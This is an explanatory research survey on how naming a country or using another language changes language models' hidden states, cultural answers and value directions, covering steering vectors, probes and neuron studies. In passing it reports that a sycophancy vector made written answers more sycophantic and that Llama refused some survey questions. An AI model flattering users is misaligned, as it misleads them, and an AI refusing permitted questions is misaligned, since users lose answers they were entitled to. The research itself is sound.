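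Vectors for a language raise the share of local answers less than vectors for a country do. Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted the states for English questions from those for their Russian translations, and the resulting vector raised the share from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the same questions, the vector from naming Russia raised it to 79.3%.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov et al., 2026) made language vectors from ordinary translated sentences and tested them on several multilingual models. The best gain for any pairing of language and region was 1.5 points, and some pairings got worse. A language cue had little room to help on this test, because the questions could already name the country, as in "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?" Even so, both results suggest that the direction for writing in Russian is largely separate from the direction for knowledge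 about life in Russia.

### A general signal to localize

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried a "universal" vector. For each country, they averaged the vectors of all the other countries and added the result to questions in the local language. The average for Turkey contains nothing from the Turkish prompts, so if adding it leads to Turkish answers, the information about which country is meant must come from the language of the question. The universal vector closed between 14% (France) and 46% (Russia) of the gap.

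Because one of the two options was always American, the vector might only have encoded "choose the option that isn't American". For the United States, the universal vector worked best when the researchers subtracted it, which supports this interpretation. They therefore wrote a version with five options, one from each country, where random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| Country | Language only | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
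|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

In this version, adding the universal vector helped every country, including the United States, so the vector must do more than steer the model away from American answers. Veselovsky and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, a cultural prompt provides both a general signal that the answer should fit some particular place and information about which place. The language can provide the information about which place, but it seldom triggers the general signal.

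The table also gives some reason to doubt that these models treat everyone as American by default. English questions that named no country led to the American option only 21.9% of the time, barely more often than guessing.

*The Culture Within* (2026) supports an American default more clearly. It measures how far naming a country moves the hidden state just before the answer, for 75 countries. Naming the United States moved the state least in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, by 52%, 54% and 73% respectively of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group. This suggests that the models already default to something close to an American setting. But naming the United States still moved the state at least half as far as naming a typical country, as one would expect if every country's name also brings the general signal to localize. The distances alone can't confirm that the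 shifts share this signal, because shifts of similar length can point in different directions.

### Variety and stereotypes

Naming a country makes a model's writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues gave several models 24 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a local recipe or a bedtime story, collected 30 answers to each, and measured how similar the answers were to one another. For Russian prompts in Gemma 2 9B, the average similarity was .265 with no country named, .312 with Russia named and .283 with the steering vector. In all five languages, answers varied more with the vector than with the country named.

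GPT-4o also judged which texts relied more on cultural stereotypes. It chose steered texts less often than texts from prompts that named the country, except in French, where it chose them more often (27% against 19%). In Bengali, the two rates were nearly equal. GPT-4o rated steered texts as more faithful to the culture in every language but Turkish. The margins of error are wide, and no one from the countries concerned checked the texts.

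Some of the sample texts suggest the vectors are imprecise about place. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkey vector named the dabke, which it described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladesh vector, it named a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. The vectors may specify a region more reliably than a country, although a few examples aren't enough to establish that.

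*YaPO* (2026) learns its steering vectors instead of averaging hidden states. It reports that averaged vectors may be good enough for short answers but restrict longer texts too much and widen the gap between prompts that name a country and those that don't.

### Where cultural information sits

If a country's name selects information the model already has, researchers should be able to find that information even when the prompt doesn't name the country. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tested this with 4,334 statements about 22 countries. They removed the countries' names and related words, then trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to identify the country. The best probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with about 4.5% by chance. Macro-F1 combines the share of a country's statements that the probe finds with how often it is right when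 it picks that country, averaged over the countries. A perfect score was impossible because some statements, such as one that tea is popular, are true of many countries.

Probe scores were above 30% at every layer and improved in the later layers. The high scores in early layers probably come in part from single words, since a probe can connect "maple syrup" with Canada before the model has done much processing. Sparse autoencoder features show a similar progression. Those in early layers respond to words like "Indian", while those in later layers respond to cuisine, institutions and politics. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries share one for tea. Several of the features most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations.

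These shared features are better evidence for a common set of concepts than the probe is, because a probe could identify the country equally well if the model used an entirely separate set of concepts for each country.

Two studies looked at individual neurons and reached conflicting conclusions. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes before updating the hidden state. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) used text from six cultures to look for neurons that are active much more often on text from some cultures than from others. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each neuron contributed to correct answers about 16 countries. It multiplied the neuron's activity by the rate at which the probability of the correct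 answer changes with that activity, which approximates the effect of switching the neuron off.

| | Namazifard and Galke | Yamamoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main location | Upper layers | Early to middle layers |
| Neurons that serve all cultures | None found | Under 1% of all neurons |
| Effect of switching the neurons off | Text from that culture becomes harder to predict | Accuracy on one set of cultural questions falls by up to 30 points |

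Namazifard and Galke found that 56.7% of the culture neurons were not specific to the culture's language, and concluded that models encode culture and language partly separately. That conclusion depends on how well their method removes the effects of language. Some of their cultural texts were in the culture's own language, such as German sentences about the importance of family. They excluded only the 1% of neurons most selective for a language, so others that respond mainly to German words may have remained. They found no neurons shared by all cultures, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because they had selected neurons that respond to only a few cultures.

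Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce this result in Gemma 3 12B. Switching off the neurons that the earlier method selected hardly changed the model's answers to cultural questions. They suspect that those neurons respond to typical words of a culture, so switching them off would affect text prediction more than question answering. Their own method has better controls, excluding neurons that help with reading the answer options or with tracking a country's name through a passage. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off the neurons it selected lowered accuracy on cultural questions from 64% to 38%, but on a test of everyday reasoning only from 80% to 75%. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, accuracy on the everyday test also fell steeply, from 77% to 52%, so the neurons selected there were less specific to culture.

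The early-to-middle location is compatible with the patching result at layers 23 to 30, because the two methods measure different stages. Neurons in earlier layers could retrieve the model's stored information about Russia at the prompt's tokens, and attention could then carry it to the last token, where the patching takes place. Poonia and Jain described a similar path for persona words.

### One store of facts or several schemes

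A model can choose a local name or dish without having a different concept of names or food. Someone in Ohio can know that Sergey is a more common name than Bill in Moscow without thinking about names as a Russian does. Similarly, a model can store both "pumpkins in Japan are green" and "pumpkins in America are orange", and the prompt can determine which one it uses.

Evidence from individual neurons fits this account of a single store. Yamamoto and colleagues asked whether culture neurons switch on a whole culture or contribute particular pieces of knowledge. A neuron that switched on a whole culture should matter for most questions about it, but the top neuron for Iran raised the probability of the correct answer on only 38% of the Iranian questions. It was also important for questions about Azerbaijan. Switching off the neurons for Mexico harmed answers about Mexico the most, and usually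 those about Spain the second most. These results suggest that the neurons contribute particular facts, some of which are shared between related countries.

A model that stores cultural facts must also select the right one, and some evidence suggests that selection is separate from content. Khanuja and colleagues built steering vectors from the features most characteristic of each country. For Egypt, texts steered with such a vector lost to texts from a prompt that named Egypt, with 5 wins, 11 losses and 9 ties. When the researchers combined the vector with a prompt that named Egypt, the steered texts won 13 comparisons and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues infer that the vector contained relevant knowledge but did not identify the country well enough by itself. The comparison somewhat favors steering, because they chose each country's steering strength partly by whether it beat the prompt that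 named the country. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for geography. It measures the state that holds the answer (Africa, for a question about Kenya) separately from the directions that determine which stored fact the model retrieves.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write out chains of cultural knowledge for five countries. The results were better in English, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic culture. If each language led to its own scheme of customs, one might instead expect Chinese to be the best language for retrieving Chinese customs. Models may simply write better in English, but the knowledge is clearly available in that language.

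A model's cultural knowledge may not be equally well organized for every country. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) traces knowledge of mythology in 18 open models and finds that cultural bias arises when the model turns its internal state into an answer, because that step suppresses knowledge the model has. An earlier study, CultureScope, instead found that models mix up their representations of less documented cultures with those of dominant ones. Both problems could exist in the same model. The mixing is closer than the suppression to a difference in how concepts are related, but it concerns how the model represents a culture in general, not what happens when a prompt names that culture.

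These experiments did not measure whether a cultural prompt rearranges a model's concepts. For that to happen, naming Japan would have to move "pumpkin" closer to "green" than to "orange" at the word itself, before the model was asked about color. The steering results don't rule out such a change, but they show that a model can give local answers much more often without it.

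## What a cultural prompt does to values

A model can name a Turkish dish for a user in Turkey without changing how it represents food, and it might handle values the same way. When told to answer as someone from Turkey, it could recall and repeat what Turkish people tend to tell pollsters about religion. But the prompt could also change how the model weighs the options, so that it chooses differently in situations that polls haven't covered. Survey answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model's answers shift at least as much when it only predicts other people's answers as when it is told to adopt their viewpoint.

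Researchers have therefore looked for the directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to values.

### Building a value direction

A value direction separates hidden states for choices that uphold a value from those for choices that go against it. Researchers usually build one from dilemmas with two options. In one example, a company may replace its religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. The procedure is the one for semantic axes, with choices in place of words. At one layer, researchers record the hidden state for the dilemma followed by each option in turn, subtract one state from the other, and average the differences over many dilemmas about related values. If $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the states for the two options in dilemma $i$, the direction is

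$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Averaging should remove whatever is specific to holidays or companies and leave what the secular options have in common, which may include more than secular values. For example, if the secular option usually means changing a rule, the vector will also contain some preference for change.

To measure a model's choices, researchers label the options A and B and compare the scores (logits) the model gives to those two letters as its next token. With $z_{\text{pos}}$ for the option that upholds the value and $z_{\text{neg}}$ for the other,

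$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}} + e^{z_{\text{neg}}}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a $P$ of .73.

### Steering across the cultural map

Dang and Masud (2026), in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, used such directions to move three small models around the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarizes answers to the World Values Survey on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, obedience and national pride, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, such as trust in others and acceptance of homosexuality. A language model wrote dilemmas about family, work and the law to match ten survey questions, five for each axis. Dang and Masud kept 600 dilemmas, using 300 to compute the directions and the other 300 to test them.

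A month later, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) extended the work in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. To check the dilemmas against people, they had 65 Vietnamese respondents answer both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. The survey and dilemma answers were significantly related for six of the ten values.

Dilemmas gave clearer results than survey questions. Asked directly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 10% of the questions when the prompt only named a country, and 30% when it also described a typical person there. Qwen3 4B answered 5 or 6 out of 10 on 40% of the questions, whatever the country. On the dilemmas, these two models and Gemma 3 4B all chose more secular and self-expressive options than their direct answers had suggested. Dang and colleagues interpret the dilemma choices as revealing latent preferences behind the direct answers. But the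 dilemmas measure the probabilities of answering "A" or "B", which are still outputs, and these could differ from the survey answers because a forced choice doesn't let the model refuse or give a middle score.

According to Dang and Masud, Llama started closest to the human data and hardly responded to steering, while Qwen and Gemma responded strongly and could overshoot. Subtracting the steering vectors reversed the shift. Increasing the steering strength past a certain point had no further effect.

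The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Naming a country or describing its typical values didn't bring Llama's answers significantly closer to the human ones. Combining the more detailed prompt with steering did, and it also helped in nearly every other pairing of model and country. The experiment's design partly explains this success. The detailed prompt states the country's typical answers to the ten survey questions behind the dilemmas, so the model can get much of the target from the prompt. Dang and colleagues also tuned the steering strength to bring the model as close as possible to the target country, though on separate dilemmas.

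Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues call this latent entanglement and measure it as the unintended movement divided by the intended movement. A ratio of 0 means that steering moves the model only along the intended axis, and a ratio of 1 means that it moves the model equally far along both.

| Model | Layers steered | Entanglement, vector alone | Entanglement, vector and country prompt |
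|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 | .72 | .53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 to 15 of 34 | .77 | .73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16 to 19 of 36 | .81 | .74 |

Among real countries, positions on the two axes correlate at .47, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this link. That seems plausible, but the coupling may also come from how the map divides its questions. It puts the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable on one axis and the same question about abortion on the other. A vector that made a model more permissive about one would probably make it more permissive about the other. The entanglement ratio measures answers, not the angle between the vectors, so it can't be used to determine whether the two value directions lie close together or are well separated but affect overlapping dilemmas.

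### Whether the prompt moves the model along the value direction

The basic vectors come from neutrally worded dilemmas that name no country. Pushing a model along a value direction changes its choices, but this doesn't show that the prompt "You are a person living in Vietnam" pushes the model along that direction.

To connect the two, one could measure how the country prompt changes the average hidden state. If $d$ is that change, the share of it that lies along the value direction is

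$$\frac{(d \cdot v)^2}{\|d\|^2\,\|v\|^2}$$

which is the square of their cosine similarity. A large share would mean that the prompt acts mainly on the value. One could then remove that part of the change and see whether the model's choices return to their default. A small share wouldn't rule out an effect on values, since the prompt also affects vocabulary, names and much else, and a small part of the change might control the choice.

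The experiments that combined a country prompt with the vector give only indirect evidence about internal changes. In Gemma, adding the prompt mostly moved the model further along the path it followed with the vector alone. In Qwen, it also changed the path's direction. But these paths are drawn on a two-dimensional map of the models' answers, and the two axes tend to move together, so quite different internal changes could produce similar paths.

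Dang and colleagues also rebuilt the vectors with the country prompt in place, which comes closest to testing whether the prompt changes the value direction. If the prompt only shifts all the states by the same amount, the shift cancels out, as it does with semantic axes, and the rebuilt vector will be identical to the original. Any difference beyond measurement error would mean the country prompt changes how the model separates a secular choice from a traditional one.

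In Llama and Gemma, the original and rebuilt vectors led to similar answers when combined with the detailed prompt. In Qwen, they led to different answers, and the rebuilt vectors produced a distinct path for each country. The Qwen result is the best hint so far that naming a country can alter a value direction, but Dang and colleagues compare the vectors by their effect on answers. A rebuilt vector could point the same way as the original but be longer, so the same steering coefficient would have a stronger effect. Nor do the similar answers in Llama and Gemma show that the directions stayed the same, since vectors that point in rather different directions can have similar effects, as the early persona vectors from OLMo-3 did.

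Both kinds of vector affect more than values. Gemma's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 60.8% by default to 56.2% with the detailed country prompt, and to 53.0% with both the prompt and the rebuilt vector. The prompt alone accounts for more than half of the total fall.

### Chinese values in six languages

The C-Voices dataset tests whether a model's values change with the language of the question, rather than with a country named in the prompt. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built it in *Same Values, Different Languages?* around twelve values that they call Chinese Social Values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The Chinese government promotes the same list as "core socialist values".

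A language model used topics from the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, to write dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it. Two reviewers, who had to agree on every dilemma, kept 14,400 of the 19,200. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish bring the total to 86,400. For each dilemma, the model being tested rates from 0 to 4 how closely the option that upholds the value resembles what it would do as an AI assistant. The table gives average ratings before any steering, on a 100-point scale.

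| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Mistral 7B supported these values least in Chinese. In one dilemma, a county governor has to decide whether to allow resorts in the mountains, and the option labeled "freedom" is to allow them. Mistral rated that option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese was that protecting nature mattered more, while its explanation in Russian stressed freedom of decision.

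It is doubtful that this reflects different values. Mistral learned mainly from English, and a model that understands a dilemma poorly may partly guess, which would pull its average toward 50. The rating scales also may not match exactly across languages. In the Japanese version as printed, the wording for a 3, "somewhat similar", also appears in the wording for a 2. Qwen3 8B looks much steadier on a second measure, the probability that it picks the option upholding the value over its alternative, which averaged between 61.7% and 62.7% in all four languages. These averages are far below the ratings of about 90, so the way of asking matters more for this model than the language does.

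Xu and colleagues then used 12,000 pairs of options from the Chinese dilemmas to build a direction for each value, and steered with these directions at the half of the layers where the two groups of states were furthest apart. Projecting states onto the directions distinguished the two kinds of option 84% of the time on dilemmas not used to build them. Steering raised Mistral's average rating by 19.9 points in Chinese and 3.5 in English, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two languages. The English ratings had less room to rise, which accounts for some of that convergence.

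In a transfer experiment, Xu and colleagues found that vectors from the Chinese dilemmas also raised the ratings in all five other languages tested, including French and Vietnamese, which they added for this experiment. They conclude that the languages partly share representations of these values. If so, the same direction for integrity, for example, can influence the choice in both Chinese and English even when the ratings differ.

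An older study, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), compared the directions themselves. It built vectors for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. One pair of texts for harmfulness consisted of a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for one on making a bomb. The study tested each vector by checking whether it scored the positive text in a new pair above the negative one. Shifting both texts' representations by the same amount wouldn't change the result. Even in the smallest model, BLOOMZ 560M, the vectors ranked more than 65% of the pairs correctly in every language in the model's training data.

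The vectors were more alike across some languages than others. In Llama 2 7B, which learned mostly from English, the English vectors differed from those of the other languages. Vectors from languages with a lot of training data worked on languages with little, but they worked less well in the other direction. The models are several generations old, and Google Translate produced the texts. Even so, the uneven pattern resembles the newer results for the Assistant Axis, which also changes most in languages with little text on the web.

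Neither study tests the hardest case, in which cultures disagree. The 2024 study's seven concepts are mostly about ordinary right and wrong, and C-Voices contrasts its values with temptations such as nepotism, bribery and racial superiority. A vector that separates integrity from deceiving people for gain might be little more than a general direction for good behavior, which would explain why it works across languages. The dilemmas about religion, abortion and authority come closer to cultural disputes. Testing their vectors in several languages would show whether languages also share vectors for values on which people differ.

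### Differences between cultures that the answers hide

*The Wedge Questions* (2026) reports that the training that turns a base model into a chatbot makes its written answers more alike across cultures but sharpens the distinctions between cultures in its hidden states. The paper calls this the Alignment Paradox. This is the reverse of the usual suspicion that a persona changes a model's answers but little inside it. The paper uses a measure called Persona Projection Divergence to find questions on which cultural personas differ internally even when their written answers barely differ.

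The measure's name suggests that it projects the states of different personas onto a common line and compares where they fall. In an invented example, a Danish and a Vietnamese persona both give a cautious, balanced reply about divorce. Comparing the two texts would show no disagreement. But if the personas' states fall at 3 and −3 on a line running from permissive to strict, they are 6 apart, which would make divorce a "wedge question".

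*The Wedge Questions* explains the sharpening by arguing that a model must know where cultures differ to stay neutral about those differences. But a model could recognize divorce as a sensitive subject and give a balanced reply without representing what Danish and Vietnamese people think. The size of a projection also depends on the length of the hidden states. If chatbot training doubled the length of every state, the distance in the example would grow from 6 to 12, even though the personas would be no better separated relative to everything else. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires correcting for scale.

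Even a sharp separation between personas might reflect knowledge about Denmark and Vietnam rather than a change in the model's own evaluation. Similarly, a historian can distinguish Roman from Greek views of marriage without holding either.

### Cultural norms against a fixed ethics direction

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, tested whether a model's own sense of right and wrong interferes with its judgments about other cultures. They proceeded as follows:

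1. They trained a probe on 6,658 short scenarios that raters in the United States, Canada and Britain had labeled right or wrong. "I protected people" is on one side and "I beat up people" on the other. The boundary between the two sides is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the probe's weights $\theta$ point straight across it toward "right".
2. They gave the model a description of a social situation and asked whether the behavior was acceptable. In one, Emily presents flowers to her host with both hands, which is good manners in Lebanon.
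3. They took the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the question and computed its cosine with $\theta$. They call this the ethical alignment of the custom.
4. They compared this alignment with how strongly the model leaned toward approving or rejecting the behavior, measured by the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

The table shows the correlation between ethical alignment and approval, for customs their own culture accepts and for behavior that breaks its rules.

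| Model | Acceptable, base | Acceptable, chatbot | Unacceptable, base | Unacceptable, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | .30 | .55 | .32 | .59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .40 | .64 | .33 | .71 |
| Mistral 7B | .50 | .70 | .22 | .60 |

Models thus tended to reject acceptable customs when their internal states for those customs were far from "right", and to approve rule-breaking when the states were close to it. Chatbot training strengthened the link in these three models, but the two Gemma 2 models showed little or none of it. Across all the models, acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to "right", and those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa were furthest away.

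These questions never named the country, because Ramezani and Xu wanted to keep the model from relying on its associations with that country. Without being told that Emily is in Lebanon, the model can only apply some default idea of manners. The regional pattern is good evidence that this default is Western, but it doesn't show how the model would judge the same scene if the question named the country.

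The correlations may also overstate the role of ethics, because $\theta$, like a truth probe read just before a reply, may partly track the answer the model is about to give. Consistent with this, alignment with $\theta$ predicted approval whether or not approval was correct. Similarly, adding $\theta$ to the states in the middle layers of Llama 2 13B made the model approve more of both acceptable and unacceptable customs. Its overall score (F1) rose, as it would for any model that had been rejecting too many acceptable customs.

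Ramezani and Xu's evidence is less open to this objection because it comes from multiple-choice questions that do name the culture. When asked whether Polish people smile a lot on meeting, Llama 2 13B answered that they smile warmly, but the correct answer was that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact. Over all the questions the chatbot version got wrong, its answers were closer to "right" than the correct answers were, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in the other five chatbots, from almost nothing to about a quarter of a standard deviation. So even when the question names Poland, a default idea of good manners appears to influence how some models represent Polish customs.

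This fits the view that a cultural prompt leaves much of a model's evaluation in place. But $\theta$ stayed fixed, so the study can't show whether naming Poland also changes the direction that separates right from wrong. Ramezani and Xu suggest building separate ethics hyperplanes for different cultures. But if each hyperplane were built from its own culture's scenarios, the hyperplanes could differ just because the scenarios do.

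### Steering the value or the answer format

The main objection to steering evidence is that a vector may act on the form of the answer instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with descriptions of behavior that is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers built steering vectors from questions that always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then changed what the letters meant without changing the vectors.

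A vector that should push the model from "taboo" toward "expected" may act on the meaning or on the answer letter. If A now means expected, B means taboo and C means normal, a vector that acts on meaning will favor A, while one that acts on the letter will still favor C, which previously meant expected. The table gives averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three contrasts like "taboo" versus "expected". Each number is the change in the log-likelihood of the target relative to its opposite, beyond the effect of random vectors.

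| Meanings of A, B and C | Push toward the old letter | Push toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters, so a test has to change the letters to distinguish them. The old letter had more effect than the meaning under every new assignment, and twice the vectors pushed slightly away from the meaning they were supposed to favor. Replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so the vectors seem to encode a position in the sequence more than a particular letter.

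Gao and colleagues also found that the push toward the old position fell by 98% when they took the states at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared. A part of the usual vector that made up 15% of its squared length carried 96% of the push. Halfway through the models, the vectors slightly favored the meaning, and the old position prevailed only from about five-eighths of the depth onward.

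The result didn't hold for a different set of moral judgments, in which people had rated actions as bad, acceptable or good. There, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments. In some tests, Qwen's results also followed the meaning while the other models' followed the position. Multiple-choice tests can also miss effects that appear in written answers. An existing vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, made written answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score. A vector for refusal raised the multiple-choice score but had no clear effect on written answers.

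Gao and colleagues cite both papers on the cultural map as work their question concerns, but they didn't test the vectors from those papers. The objection is less serious there, partly because the steered layers lie at about half of the models' depth or earlier. Dang and Masud also assigned the two values to A and B at random for each dilemma, so a vector that simply favored A would help each value equally often.

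Random assignment doesn't fully remove the effect of a letter preference. If a model's score for the secular option is 2 points above the traditional one, $P$ is .88. A vector that adds 3 points to A raises $P$ to .99 when A is the secular option and lowers it to .27 when A is the traditional one. The average falls to .63, which would look like a move toward traditional values. A vector that adds 3 points to B produces the same fall, so a letter preference moves the average toward the middle when steering in either direction. In the experiments, reversing the vector reversed the movement on the map, which a letter preference can't explain, though a preference for agreeing or for changing the rules still might.

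The objection applies more strongly to C-Voices because the option that upholds the value is always A. However, Xu and colleagues also tested their vectors on 371 open-ended questions from FLAMES, an existing Chinese benchmark where there is no letter to choose. A separate model scored the replies for harmlessness, and the scores rose in all four categories. This makes it unlikely that the vectors affect only the answer format. It doesn't show that they are specific to Chinese values, because a general direction for good behavior would also make replies less harmful.

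### The missing comparison of axes

The most direct test would build value or semantic axes from the same material under several national-culture prompts and compare the angles between them, as Kozlowski and colleagues did for liberal and conservative personas. No such study has turned up. Dang and colleagues have already rebuilt the vectors needed for this test for four countries and two axes. Comparing a country's vector with the original would show whether its direction or only its length had changed, and comparing the two axes within each country would show whether the prompt had changed the relation between them.

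The political result may not apply to cultural prompts, because a prompt such as "You are a person living in Denmark" names no opponent. Such a prompt might barely change the angles between values and still lead the model to choose the options that Danes choose.
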